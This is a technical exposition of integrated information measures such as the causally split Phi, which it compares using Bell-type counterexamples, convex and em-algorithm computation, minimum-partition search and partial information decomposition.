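$$\sum_w q(w)\,q(y_2|w)\,q(y_1|x_1,w) = p(y_2)\,p(y_1|x_1,y_2),$$

so a source with two values reproduces every system in the family and the true divergence is 0 in all 500 cases. The published numbers must come from a failure of the computation. It is telling that they did not fall as $W$ grew.

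Langer's thesis omits the example and uses a simulated network of three binary units instead. In that network, $\Phi_{CII}$ stayed visibly above $\Phi_{CIS}$ even when $W$ had 4,096 values. Langer said this might still be too few and left the conjecture open. But 64 values suffice for three binary units, so the size of $W$ cannot explain the gap, and either the models differ or the search missed the minimum.

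### Three units: the conjecture is true

The system whose $\Phi_{CIS}$ rises from 0 to 1 bit when we merge units 1 and 2 is a counterexample with three units. Unit 1 takes the value of a fair outside coin $W$, unit 2 takes the value $W$ XOR $x_3$, and unit 3 takes the value of its own fresh coin. If the past values are independent fair coins, so are the present values, so the system can run indefinitely with the same statistics.

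With each unit as its own part, $\Phi_{CIS} = 0$, although the pair $(y_1,y_2)$ depends on $x_3$.

In $\mathcal{M}_{CII}$ this cannot happen. Units 1 and 2 respond only to their own pasts and to $W$, so

$$q(y_1,y_2|x) = \sum_w q(w)\,q(y_1|x_1,w)\,q(y_2|x_2,w),$$

which does not involve $x_3$. The divergence from $p$ to any distribution with this property is at least the conditional mutual information $I(Y_1,Y_2;X_3|X_1,X_2)$, which is 1 bit here. $\Phi_T$ is also 1 bit, since the only cross-influence is that of unit 3 on unit 2, and $\Phi_{CII}$ lies between the two. Hence $\Phi_{CII} = 1$ bit. Langer and Ay consider only strictly positive distributions, but a little noise in each unit makes every combination possible and hardly changes the result.

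### Two units: Bell's theorem

The argument about pairs does not help with two units, because the only pair is the whole system. The answer for that case comes from the foundations of quantum mechanics.

In a Bell experiment, a source sends two particles to distant laboratories. In each one, the experimenter chooses one of two measurement settings and obtains one of two outcomes. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the settings and $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the outcomes. Because no signal can pass between the laboratories in time, neither outcome, taken alone, may depend on the distant setting:

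$$q(y_1|x) = q(y_1|x_1), \qquad q(y_2|x) = q(y_2|x_2).$$

Physicists call these the **no-signalling** conditions, and they are exactly the constraints of $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$ for two units. In a *local hidden-variable model*, both particles carry some shared information $W$ from the source, and each particle's outcome depends only on $W$ and its own setting. These models are exactly $\mathcal{M}_{CII}$. John Bell proved in 1964 that quantum mechanics predicts outcome probabilities that satisfy the no-signalling conditions but that no local hidden-variable model can produce. So $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$ is larger than $\mathcal{M}_{CII}$ for two binary units as well.

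van Dam, Gill and Grünwald, in *The statistical strength of nonlocality proofs*, measure how much evidence such an experiment provides against local models. Their measure is the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the quantum distribution to any local one, which is $\Phi_{CII}$ with settings in place of past states. In the strongest two-party experiment they examined, the outcomes obey the rule

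$$y_1 \text{ XOR } y_2 = x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$$

about 85% of the time for each pair of settings. In the nearest local model they obey it 75% of the time. If all four pairs of settings are equally likely, the divergence is 0.046 bits, while $\Phi_{CIS}$ is 0.

### The extreme case

Suppose that two units always obey this rule, and that each present value, taken alone, is equally likely to be either of its two values. Physicists call this a Popescu-Rohrlich box, and its correlation is stronger than quantum mechanics allows. Neither value alone depends on the past, so $\Phi_{CIS} = 0$.

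To find $\Phi_{CII}$, we first consider units that follow fixed rules $y_1 = f_1(x_1)$ and $y_2 = f_2(x_2)$. Across the four past states, each of the values $f_1(0)$, $f_1(1)$, $f_2(0)$ and $f_2(1)$ appears twice, so $f_1(x_1)$ XOR $f_2(x_2)$ equals 1 in an even number of states. But $x_1$ AND $x_2$ equals 1 in only one state, so fixed rules break the required relation in at least one of the four. The same limit applies to mixtures of fixed rules, so when the past states are equally likely, no member of $\mathcal{M}_{CII}$ satisfies the relation with probability above 3/4.

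Let $s(x)$ be the probability that a member $q$ of $\mathcal{M}_{CII}$ satisfies the relation after past state $x$. In the actual system, two present states satisfy it, each with probability 1/2. The best $q$ can do is to divide $s(x)$ equally between them, so

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \ge \sum_x \tfrac14\log_2\frac{1}{s(x)} \ge \log_2\frac43,$$

where the second step holds because the average of $s(x)$ is at most 3/4 and the logarithm is concave. A mixture reaches this limit. For each past state there is a pair of rules that fails only there. For example, two units that always agree fail only after 11. Choose among the four pairs with equal probability, and let a shared coin decide whether to reverse both outputs. Then $s(x) = 3/4$ in every state and

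$$\Phi_{CII} = \log_2\tfrac43 \approx 0.415 \text{ bits}.$$

Grudka, Horodecki and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Contextuality*, obtained a formula that contains this value. They call the quantity the relative entropy of contextuality, and *Axiomatic approach to contextuality and nonlocality* (2015) describes it as an extension of the measure that van Dam and colleagues use. If the relation holds with probability $\alpha \ge 3/4$ after every past state, the formula gives

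$$\Phi_{CII} = 2 - \alpha\log_2 3 - h(\alpha), \qquad h(\alpha) = -\alpha\log_2\alpha - (1-\alpha)\log_2(1-\alpha).$$

This is 0 at $\alpha = 3/4$, 0.046 bits at the quantum value of 0.854, and 0.35 bits at 0.99. The gap therefore persists under noise, including when distributions are strictly positive, as Langer and Ay require.

It also holds under their requirement of stationarity. The system settles into a distribution in which 00 and 11 each have probability 1/3, and 01 and 10 each have probability 1/6. The probabilities with which a mixture fails in the four states must add up to at least 1. The divergence is smallest when the mixture fails with probability 1/2 after 01 and after 10, and never after 00 or 11. It is then $\tfrac13\log_2 2$, so $\Phi_{CII} = 1/3$ bit while $\Phi_{CIS}$ is still 0.

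The difference between these systems and the members of $\mathcal{M}_{CII}$ is hard to see by looking at one step at a time. *On Contextuality as a Feature of Logic and Probability Theory* (2026) describes distributions like this as locally consistent but globally inconsistent. Each of the four past states has an ordinary distribution of present states, but no single distribution over the units' responses to all their possible pasts fits all four.

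### How much this matters for $\Phi_{CIS}$

Two ordinary units can behave like a Popescu-Rohrlich box if one receives input from the other. For example, unit 1 can take the value of an outside coin $W$ while unit 2 takes the value $W$ XOR ($x_1$ AND $x_2$). Unit 2 then depends on the past of unit 1, and $\Phi_T$ is 0.5 bits when all past states are equally likely. This influence can't be detected from unit 2 alone because the coin randomizes its value.

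The influence of unit 1 on unit 2 stays hidden only if the coin is exactly fair. If $W$ is 1 nine times out of ten, the transfer entropy from unit 1 to unit 2 is 0.27 bits, and $\Phi_{CIS}$ is at least that large. Wood and Spekkens prove that every causal model that reproduces correlations outside the local set, while keeping the no-signalling conditions, needs this kind of **fine-tuning**, in which parameters cancel exactly. They also point out that correlations inside and outside the local set have the same conditional independences, so an algorithm whose only input is a list of independences cannot tell them apart. $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$ is too large for the same reason, since it is defined only by conditional independences among the observed variables.

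Natural systems are rarely so finely tuned, so $\Phi_{CIS}$ will seldom be exactly 0 for a system with strong cross-influences. But the projection is a search through all of $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$, and the nearest member may be finely tuned even when the actual system is not. Suppose the coin in the three-unit system is 1 nine times out of ten. $\Phi_{CII}$ and $\Phi_T$ are still 1 bit, because $y_1$ and $y_2$ together still reveal $x_3$, but $\Phi_{CIS}$ is only 0.53 bits. The projection is the version with the fair coin, in which unit 3 influences unit 2 just as before. The supposedly split system still has the connection, only better hidden, which is the fault that Langer and Ay suspected.

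Linear Gaussian systems do not have this problem. Their split version is $Y = A'X + E'$ with $A'$ diagonal. If we take $W$ to be the noise $E'$, each $y_i$ is a function of $x_i$ and $W$, so the system belongs to $\mathcal{M}_{CII}$ (with a source that takes a continuous range of values). The two split models are therefore the same for linear Gaussian systems. In the examples where they differ, the past determines whether the present values agree, but in a linear Gaussian system the past shifts the present values without changing how their noise is correlated.

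### Other kinds of graph

Statisticians also use graphs other than chain graphs. When Langer and Ay remove $W$ from their drawing, they replace it with a two-headed arrow, $y_1 \leftrightarrow y_2$, which stands for an unobserved common source. In such graphs, a route is blocked at a variable where two arrowheads meet, unless we condition on that variable. Two routes lead from $x_2$ to $y_1$. The one through $y_2$ is blocked because two arrowheads meet there, and conditioning on $x_1$ blocks the other. This gives $Y_1 \perp X_2 \mid X_1$, and by symmetry $Y_2 \perp X_1 \mid X_2$. The graph implies no other independences, so it expresses exactly the two-unit constraints of $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$.

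Andersson, Madigan and Perlman proposed another way of reading chain graphs, which gives the same result. Under their convention, the graph of the diagonally split model, with its undirected line between $y_1$ and $y_2$, represents the constraints of the causally split model. Langer and Ay's claim that no chain graph can express these constraints, even with hidden variables added, is therefore too strong for two units, where their own graph with $W$ expresses them. But no such graph can supply a mechanism for every distribution that satisfies the constraints, such as the Popescu-Rohrlich box.

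With three or more units, even the constraints have no exact counterpart. Both kinds of graph then imply a condition for every group of units, not just for single ones. For units 1 and 2 it is

$$q(y_1,y_2|x) = q(y_1,y_2|x_1,x_2).$$

The no-signalling conditions for three laboratories include the same requirement, since two experimenters who combine their results must not be able to learn the third one's setting. $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$ does not impose these group conditions, and the three-unit system violates one of them.

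Adding the group conditions to the definition would give a split model between $\mathcal{M}_{CII}$ and $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$. Its Φ would be 1 bit for the three-unit system, though still 0 for the Popescu-Rohrlich box. Unlike $\Phi_{CIS}$, this Φ could not increase when we merge units into larger parts. Every condition for a coarse partition would also be a condition for a finer one, so merging could never shrink the split model. Merging cannot increase $\Phi_{CII}$ either, because two units that respond separately to $W$ are a special case of one larger part that responds to it.

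## How are the values computed?

Mutual information and stochastic interaction are combinations of entropies, so they can be computed directly from the joint distribution. Computing $\Phi_{CIS}$ requires searching for the nearest distribution in the causally split model and, if the partition isn't given, a second search over partitions.

### Discrete variables

The best split distribution keeps the actual past, $q(x) = p(x)$, so the search only has to find the probabilities $q(y|x)$. For two binary units, one constraint is that $y_1 = 0$ must be equally likely after the past states 00 and 01:

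$$q(00|00) + q(01|00) = q(00|01) + q(01|01),$$

where each term lists $y_1y_2$ and then $x_1x_2$. All the constraints are linear equations of this kind. The divergence is a constant minus $\sum p(x,y)\log_2 q(y|x)$, which makes it a convex function of the unknowns. Minimizing a convex function under linear equations is a **convex program**, and a convex program has no local minima apart from the global one.

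The divergence from $p$ can't have separate local minima among split distributions with the same past. If a coin toss at each step decides which of two such distributions the system follows, each unit's present, taken alone, still depends only on its own past, so the mixture is also a split distribution. Its divergence from $p$ is at most the average of the other two, so mixtures connect the two distributions without passing through a peak in the divergence.

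Amari and colleagues nevertheless call this model curved, which is correct for the model as a whole. A mixture of two distributions in the model can fall outside it when their pasts differ. Suppose one system always starts in 00 and has $y_1 = 0$, while another always starts in 01 and has $y_1 = 1$. In neither does $y_1$ depend on $x_2$, because $x_2$ never varies. In a half-and-half mixture, $x_1$ is always 0 and $y_1$ always equals $x_2$, so $y_1$ depends on $x_2$ even given $x_1$. Only the slice of $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$ with the same past distribution as $p$ is flat in ordinary probabilities. The projection lies in that slice, but there is still no general formula for the projection.

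The size of the problem is a greater obstacle than its shape. With $n$ binary units there are $4^n - 2^n$ unknowns and $n(2^n - 2)$ equations:

| Binary units | Unknowns | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 56 | 18 |
| 5 | 992 | 150 |
| 10 | 1,047,552 | 10,220 |

Langer and Ay used a general-purpose minimizer from the Python package SciPy and found $\Phi_{CIS}$ very slow to calculate for more than three units. The slowness probably came from the minimizer, since software written for convex programs easily handles a thousand unknowns. Data are also a limit at ten units, where the joint distribution has about a million entries. A minute of brain recording at 100 samples per second has 6,000 time steps, far too few to estimate that distribution.

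### Gaussian variables

Researchers who work with recordings therefore usually assume that the signals are Gaussian. A stationary Gaussian system of ten units has only 155 covariances to estimate. For the linear system $Y = AX + E$, the nearest split version $Y = A'X + E'$ has a diagonal matrix $A'$. Oizumi and colleagues find it by setting the derivatives of the divergence to zero, which adds a condition on $A'$ to the equation for the leftover noise:

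$$\big(\Sigma(X)(A-A')^{T}\,\Sigma(E')^{-1}\big)_{ii} = 0 \text{ for every } i,$$

$$\Sigma(E') = \Sigma(E) + (A-A')\,\Sigma(X)\,(A-A')^{T}.$$

The solution gives $\Phi_{CIS} = \tfrac12\log_2(|\Sigma(E')|/|\Sigma(E)|)$. For larger parts, $A'$ has a block for each part, and the first equation applies to every entry in the blocks.

The published formulas contain two errors. Amari and colleagues invert the ratio of determinants, which would make the measure negative. Oizumi and colleagues' preprint and the summary by Mediano and colleagues both omit the transpose from the first equation. This makes no difference when $A - A'$ is symmetric, but otherwise it can give the wrong $A'$. For example, if unit 1 receives input from unit 2 and their past values are correlated, the best $A'$ should account for the information $x_1$ carries about $x_2$, and the equation without the transpose can leave this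 out.

Each equation contains the other's unknown, so a computer has to solve them by repeated approximation. One method is to hold $\Sigma(E')$ fixed, which makes the first equation linear in $A'$, solve for $A'$, then update $\Sigma(E')$ from the second equation and repeat.

### A Gaussian swap

Consider two units that take over most of each other's last value:

$$y_1 = 0.9\,x_2 + e_1, \qquad y_2 = 0.9\,x_1 + e_2,$$

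where the noise terms are independent with variance 1. In the stationary state the two units are uncorrelated, and each has variance $1/(1-0.81) = 5.26$. If the diagonal entries of $A'$ are $a$ and $b$, the second equation gives

$$|\Sigma(E')| = 5.26^2\,\big[(1+a^2)(1+b^2) - 0.81(a+b)^2\big].$$

Setting $A'$ to the diagonal of $A$, which is zero here, solves both equations and gives $\tfrac12\log_2 5.26^2 = 2.40$ bits, the same as the mutual information and stochastic interaction. This point is a saddle, because moving $a$ and $b$ away from zero in the same direction lowers the determinant, while moving them in opposite directions raises it. When $a = b$, the bracket equals $1 - 1.24a^2 + a^4$, which is smallest at $a^2 = 0.62$, or $a = \pm 0.787$, where the divergence is 2.05 bits.

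The error variances show what these solutions do:

| $a = b$ | Error in $(y_1+y_2)/\sqrt2$ | Error in $(y_1-y_2)/\sqrt2$ | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 2.40 |
| 0.787 | 1.07 | 15.99 | 2.05 |
| −0.787 | 15.99 | 1.07 | 2.05 |

Exchanging two values doesn't change their sum, so a model in which each unit keeps most of its own value predicts the sum almost as well as the real system, where the error variance is 1, but predicts the difference badly. If each unit instead reverses the sign of its value, the model predicts the difference well and the sum badly. An iterative solver that starts from zero never finds either solution, because zero already satisfies the equations.

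The best split version of the binary swap combined the same two strategies, using a coin flip to choose between keeping and reversing. A Gaussian split model cannot do this, since a mixture of two different Gaussians is not Gaussian. But $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$ contains the mixture, and the system's divergence from it is about 1.82 bits. The formula's 2.05 bits is therefore only an upper bound on the minimum over all split distributions, even though the system is exactly Gaussian. The transfer entropy from either unit to the other gives a lower bound of 1.20 bits.

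The pair of nonzero solutions exists only when the coupling is stronger than $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. With weaker coupling, zero is the only solution, but it still isn't the minimum over all distributions, because the divergence falls if the units keep their values almost exactly on a small share of the steps. The formula is exact for the one-way system with $\Phi_{CIS} = 0.5$ bits, since the transfer entropy gives a lower bound of 0.5 bits.

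The function to minimize is convex for discrete variables, with $q(y|x)$ as the unknowns. Mediano and colleagues write that it is also convex for Gaussian variables, but the swap is a counterexample when $A'$ is the unknown, because the function is higher at zero than at the minima on either side. The calculation should therefore start from several values of $A'$ and keep the smallest result.

### The em-algorithm for $\Phi_{CII}$

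Langer and Ay calculate $\Phi_{CII}$ with the **em-algorithm**, which alternates between guessing the hidden source $W$ and refitting the units:

1. Fix the number of values of $W$, and choose starting probabilities $q(w)$ and $q(y_i|x_i,w)$ at random.
2. For each observed transition, calculate how probable each value of $W$ is under the current $q$. This gives a joint distribution $r(x,y,w) = p(x,y)\,q(w|x,y)$.
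3. Set $q(x) = p(x)$, $q(w) = r(w)$ and $q(y_i|x_i,w) = r(y_i|x_i,w)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the divergence stops falling.

Steps 2 and 3 are both projections with exact formulas, so the divergence never increases. For the binary swap, let $W$ have two equally likely values. Under the first value, each unit keeps its own past value with probability $k$, and under the second, with probability $1-k$. One round replaces $k$ by $k^2/(k^2+(1-k)^2)$.

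| Round | $k$ | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.600 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 0.692 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.962 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

The algorithm finds the coin that chooses between keeping and reversing, and the result approaches the correct value of 1 bit. If it starts at $k = 0.5$, it stays there, the source has no effect on the units, and the divergence remains at 2 bits. Langer and Ay point out that whenever the algorithm starts with $W$ independent of the system, the divergence likewise stays at the value of stochastic interaction.

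The algorithm can also end in a local minimum when it starts from a random point. Langer and Ay ran it 100 times for each setting of a two-unit network and ten times for a five-unit network, and kept the smallest result. Some of the 100 runs still ended in local minima, though the gap between good and bad runs narrowed as they allowed $W$ more values. They found the algorithm more reliable than their method for $\Phi_{CIS}$, and faster for larger networks. But restarting it doesn't guarantee finding the global minimum, as the spurious divergences in their 500 test systems showed.

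For binary units there is a way to avoid local minima altogether. Since every member of the split model is a mixture of the $4^n$ combinations of fixed rules, we can list the combinations and search only for their weights. This is a convex program with 16 unknowns for two units and 1,024 for five. If $f(x)$ is the present state that a combination $f$ produces, each round multiplies its weight by

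$$\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{p(f(x)|x)}{q(f(x)|x)}.$$

This is the em-algorithm with the units' responses held fixed. As long as every weight starts above zero, it converges to the true minimum.

### The diagonally split and decoding measures

Langer and Ay compute $\Phi_{DS}$ by **iterative scaling**, which starts with a uniform $q$ and adjusts it to match one marginal of $p$ at a time. The method multiplies $q(x,y)$ by $p(x)/q(x)$ to match the past, then multiplies the updated $q$ by $p(y)/q(y)$, and then by $p(x_i,y_i)/q(x_i,y_i)$ for each unit in turn. Each correction disturbs the earlier ones, so the cycle is repeated, and the disturbances shrink until all the marginals match. Because each factor depends only on $x$, on $y$ or on a single pair $(x_i,y_i)$, $q$ stays in the model and converges to the only projection of $p$ onto it.

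Computing $\Phi_{MD}$ requires a search over a single number, $\beta$. The recovered information $I^*$ is concave in $\beta$, so it has only one peak. For Gaussian systems, Mediano and colleagues derived a new formula for $I^*$ because the formula in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* was wrong, although the simulations in that paper were correct.

### Searching for the minimum information partition

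Each of these methods gives the value for one partition. A system of $N$ units can be divided into two parts in $2^{N-1}-1$ ways, which is 8,191 for 14 units and about $6 \times 10^{29}$ for 100, so testing every division quickly becomes impossible as $N$ grows.

Hidaka and Oizumi (2017), in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, found a shortcut for one measure, the mutual information between the two parts. This is not the $I(X;Y)$ between past and present. It measures how far the parts are from complete independence. The shortcut relies on a property called **submodularity**. For any two sets of units $S$ and $T$, a submodular function satisfies

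$$f(S) + f(T) \ge f(S\cup T) + f(S\cap T).$$

Adding a unit to a small set raises the function at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Entropy has this property because a new unit never adds more uncertainty when we already know more of the other units, so the mutual information between a set and the rest of the system has it too.

In 1998 the mathematician Maurice Queyranne published an algorithm that finds the exact minimum of such a function. It orders the units, starting with any one of them and always adding the unit that leaves the least uncertainty about those already chosen. Queyranne proved that, of all the divisions that separate the last two units in this order, the one that cuts off the final unit alone has the lowest value. The algorithm records this division and merges the last two units into one. Merging them can't rule out a better division,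 because no division that separates them is better than the one recorded. The algorithm then repeats the procedure with one element fewer.

In one example, four units each take one of two values with equal probability. Units 1 and 2 always have the same value, as do units 3 and 4, and the two pairs are independent.

- **Round 1.** Start with unit 1. Unit 2 comes next, since it leaves no uncertainty about unit 1. Units 3 and 4 are tied, so take 3 and then 4. Cutting off unit 4 loses 1 bit. Glue 3 and 4 together.
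- **Round 2.** The order is 1, 2, {3,4}. Cutting off {3,4} loses 0 bits. Glue 2 to {3,4}.
- **Round 3.** Only 1 and {2,3,4} are left, and separating them loses 1 bit.

The smallest of the three is the division into the two pairs, which is the correct answer. For $N$ units the algorithm produces $N-1$ candidates, using a number of evaluations that grows as $N^3$. Hidaka and Oizumi checked the algorithm against a full search for up to 16 units and found the same partition every time. For 40 units the algorithm took one second, while a full search would take an estimated 123 days. For 1,000 units it took 2.7 hours.

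### How accurate is the search for $\Phi_{CIS}$?

Neither $\Phi_{SI}$ nor $\Phi_{CIS}$ is submodular, so the proof for Queyranne's algorithm does not cover them. Jun Kitazono, Ryota Kanai and Masafumi Oizumi tested the algorithm on both measures in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*. They generated random Gaussian systems of 14 units, 100 for each setting, and compared the algorithm's results with those of a full search.

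For $\Phi_{SI}$ the algorithm always found the right partition. For $\Phi_{CIS}$ it was right every time when the connections were random throughout, and 97% of the time when the system consisted of two halves with no connections between them. When it failed, it returned the second- or third-best partition, which gave a value only slightly too high but cut one unit off from the rest instead of dividing the system into halves. These errors therefore matter mainly to someone who wants to know where a network divides.

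For larger systems, Kitazono and colleagues checked Queyranne's algorithm against a random search that moves among the possible partitions and favors those with low values. Several copies of the search run in parallel, some with a stronger preference for low values than others, and they exchange positions so that none of them gets stuck. The two methods found the same partition in all 80 systems of 50 units tested for $\Phi_{SI}$ and all 80 systems of 20 units tested for $\Phi_{CIS}$. For each 20-unit system, Queyranne's algorithm used 2,679 evaluations, while the random search needed over 120,000 before it settled. Agreement between two such different methods is good evidence that they found the right partition, but a full search of the 20-unit systems would have been conclusive. It would have tested only 524,287 partitions and, by the team's timings, taken under two hours per system.

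They repeated the tests on electrical recordings from a monkey's cortex, and the algorithm made no errors with either measure on 100 random selections of 14 electrodes. For all 64 channels they tested only $\Phi_{SI}$, because each evaluation of $\Phi_{CIS}$ involves solving the Gaussian equations by iteration, which is slow. Their fitted curves imply that one search for 100 units takes about 200 seconds with $\Phi_{SI}$ and more than two days with $\Phi_{CIS}$. For new data they recommend checking the algorithm against a full search on small random subsets, and then against the random search on larger ones.

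These timings are for systems whose units are already chosen. In integrated information theory, researchers must also find the **complex**, the subset of units with the highest Φ, which means repeating the partition search for many subsets. Queyranne's algorithm does not apply to the search over subsets, which Kitazono and colleagues left for later work.

*Information integration in large brain networks* uses the correlations between units to choose a short list of plausible partitions, and calculates $\Phi_{CIS}$ only for those. This is much faster, but the list may leave out the partition where $\Phi_{CIS}$ is smallest.

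### Normalization and the number of parts

Two parts can share no more information than the smaller one can hold, so the minimum tends to fall on divisions that cut off a single unit. To correct for this, Balduzzi and Tononi choose the partition where the measure is smallest after division by

$$K = (r-1)\,\min_k H(M_k),$$

where $r$ is the number of parts and $M_k$ is the state of part $k$. The value they report is the one before division.

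Normalizing by entropy works badly for continuous signals. The entropy of a continuous variable can be negative, and it changes with the unit of measurement, so the choice of partition could depend on whether the researcher records volts or millivolts. Normalization also breaks submodularity, even for mutual information, so Queyranne's algorithm is no longer guaranteed to find the minimum. In their simulations, Mediano and colleagues avoided the issue by leaving the measures unnormalized and considering only divisions into equal halves. An eight-unit network has 35 such divisions.

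Hidaka and Oizumi extended the search to three or more parts, and *Polynomial algorithm for k-partition minimization of monotone submodular function* (Hidaka, 2018) covers the general case. The amount of computation grows as $N^{3(k-1)}$ for $k$ parts, or $N^6$ for three parts. Kitazono and colleagues argue that two parts are enough without normalization, because dividing a system further can only increase the loss. This holds for $\Phi_{SI}$, and for $\Phi_{CIS}$ when the search is restricted to Gaussian systems, as theirs was, but it can fail for $\Phi_{CIS}$ with discrete variables.

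Take three binary units whose past values are independent fair coins, and a fresh outside coin $W$ at each step:

$$y_1 = W, \qquad y_2 = W \text{ XOR } x_3, \qquad y_3 = W \text{ XOR } x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2 \text{ XOR } x_3.$$

Taken alone, each present value is a fair coin whatever the past was, so $\Phi_{CIS} = 0$ when all three units are separate. But whether the present values of any two units differ depends on the past value of the third, so every division into two parts gives at least 1 bit. The system therefore appears strongly integrated if the search for the minimum covers only two-part divisions, even though the minimum is 0 once the three-part division is included.

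### Software

Kitazono and Oizumi published *phi_toolbox*, the MATLAB code that accompanies the partition searches above. Langer and Ay released C++ code for $\Phi_{CII}$, $\Phi_{SI}$ and $\Phi_{DS}$, and the Python code they used for $\Phi_{CIS}$. PyPhi calculates integrated information theory's own interventional measures, so its Φ is not comparable with the output of either package.

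## Does influence between parts amount to integration?

$\Phi_{CIS}$ measures influence between parts, which is not always what people mean by integration. Suppose unit 2 takes the value of a fresh coin flip at every step. In one system, unit 1 copies unit 2's last value. In another, unit 1 becomes $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two units' last values. If the past values are independent fair coins, $\Phi_{CIS}$ is 1 bit in both systems, because the transfer entropy from unit 2 to unit 1 and the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ are both 1 bit. But only the second system combines the two past values, giving a result that can't be predicted from either one alone.

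### Redundancy, unique information and synergy

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates three kinds of information with two letters. If one letter contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither is useful alone, and the message is **synergistic** information. If both letters contain the same plain message, the information is **redundant**. Information that only one letter contains is **unique** to it.

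Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced partial information decomposition in 2010 to separate these kinds. For two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$, it requires

$$I(X_1;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_2,$$

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the last gives $I(X_2;Y|X_1) = \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$. If the target is $y_1$, the left side is the transfer entropy from unit 2 to unit 1. Transfer entropy therefore adds what unit 2 contributes alone to what it contributes only in combination with unit 1. The whole bit is unique in the copying system and synergistic in the XOR system.

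There are three equations for four unknowns, so the decomposition also needs a definition of redundancy, and researchers have not agreed on one.

### Sixteen kinds of information

In a system of two units, information can be redundant, unique to unit 1, unique to unit 2 or synergistic, both in the past values and in the present ones. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, pair the four kinds in the past with the four in the present. This gives 16 "atoms", which add up to $I(X;Y)$. The atom Syn→Un₁, for example, is information that the two past values provide only together and that ends up in unit 1 alone.

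They group the atoms into six modes:

| Where the information was | In both units | In unit 1 only | In unit 2 only | Only in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both units | storage | erasure | erasure | upward causation |
| In unit 1 only | duplication | storage | transfer | upward causation |
| In unit 2 only | duplication | transfer | storage | upward causation |
| Only in the pair | downward causation | downward causation | downward causation | storage |

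To see which atoms each measure responds to, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond integrated information*, built systems that contain one bit of a single kind. $\Phi_{CIS}$ is positive for duplication, transfer and downward causation, and zero for everything else. The same atoms make up transfer entropy:

$$\text{TE}(1\to2) = \text{Syn}{\to}\text{Red} + \text{Syn}{\to}\text{Un}_2 + \text{Un}_1{\to}\text{Red} + \text{Un}_1{\to}\text{Un}_2.$$

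Only the last term is plain transfer. The table's last column is missing because the causally split model constrains each present value separately.

The formula also explains why the two transfer entropies add up to 2 bits when both units compute XOR, although only 1 bit passes from past to present. That bit is of the kind Syn→Red, which both transfer entropies include, so the sum counts it twice.

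### What whole-minus-sum Φ contains

Barrett and Seth's measure, the information of the whole minus that of the parts, contains a different mixture of atoms. It equals the seven atoms that involve synergy plus the two transfer atoms, minus Red→Red. The measure counts Red→Red once in the whole but subtracts it twice, because each part's own information includes it. This is why the measure can be negative.

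Mediano and colleagues add the missing term back to obtain a revised measure, $\Phi_R$. With the redundancy function they chose,

$$\Phi_R = I(X;Y) - \sum_i I(X_i;Y_i) + \min_{i,j} I(X_i;Y_j).$$

For the two copying units that always agree, this version gives $1 - 2 + 1 = 0$, where the original measure gives $-1$. Neither version counts duplication. If unit 2 copies unit 1 while unit 1 keeps its own value, both versions give 0, but $\Phi_{CIS}$ is 1 bit.

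Three systems of logic gates show how much a single number can hide. In each, the past values are independent fair coins:

| System | Only nonzero atom | Whole minus sum | $\Phi_{CIS}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 copies unit 1, unit 1 is a fresh coin | Un₁→Un₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 takes $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, unit 2 is a fresh coin | Syn→Un₁ | 1 | 1 |
| The present pair is random, but $y_1$ XOR $y_2$ equals $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ | Syn→Syn | 1 | 0 |

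The third system has the same joint distribution as two unconnected units that each combine their own past value with one shared coin flip, so its Syn→Syn atom can be 1 bit when neither unit acts on the other. The same distribution arises if unit 1 takes the value of a coin flip $W$ and unit 2 takes $W$ XOR $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, in which case unit 1 does act on unit 2.

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, say that the results support causal conclusions only if the distribution comes from interventions, and otherwise describe prediction. In the third system, even intervening on the past cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, because they respond identically. A researcher has to observe the coin to tell them apart.

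The distinction between atoms matters in real data too. Mediano and colleagues analysed heart rate and breathing in 40 healthy people watching the film *Fantasia*. Transfer entropy was higher from breath to heart than from heart to breath, but the difference came mainly from synergistic information, and plain transfer did not differ significantly. In 1,053 sets of time series from biological, physical, social and simulated systems, transfer entropy correlated across variables with how much information each variable stored about itself (0.17 on average). The correlation fell to about zero once the researchers controlled for duplication, which both quantities include.

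### The choice of redundancy function

The 2025 paper describes its framework as 15 equations for 16 unknowns, completed by one more definition. Nine of the equations are ordinary mutual informations, but the other six come from partial information decompositions, each of which already requires a redundancy function. The framework therefore depends on definitions more than this description suggests.

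Any redundancy function with a few basic properties gives the same atoms for the three gate systems. The choice of function matters a great deal for the swap, where the present pair is a copy of the past pair with its members exchanged. A copy of two independent bits is the "two-bit copy", the standard test case in this literature, and proposals disagree about whether the two sources share any information about their copy.

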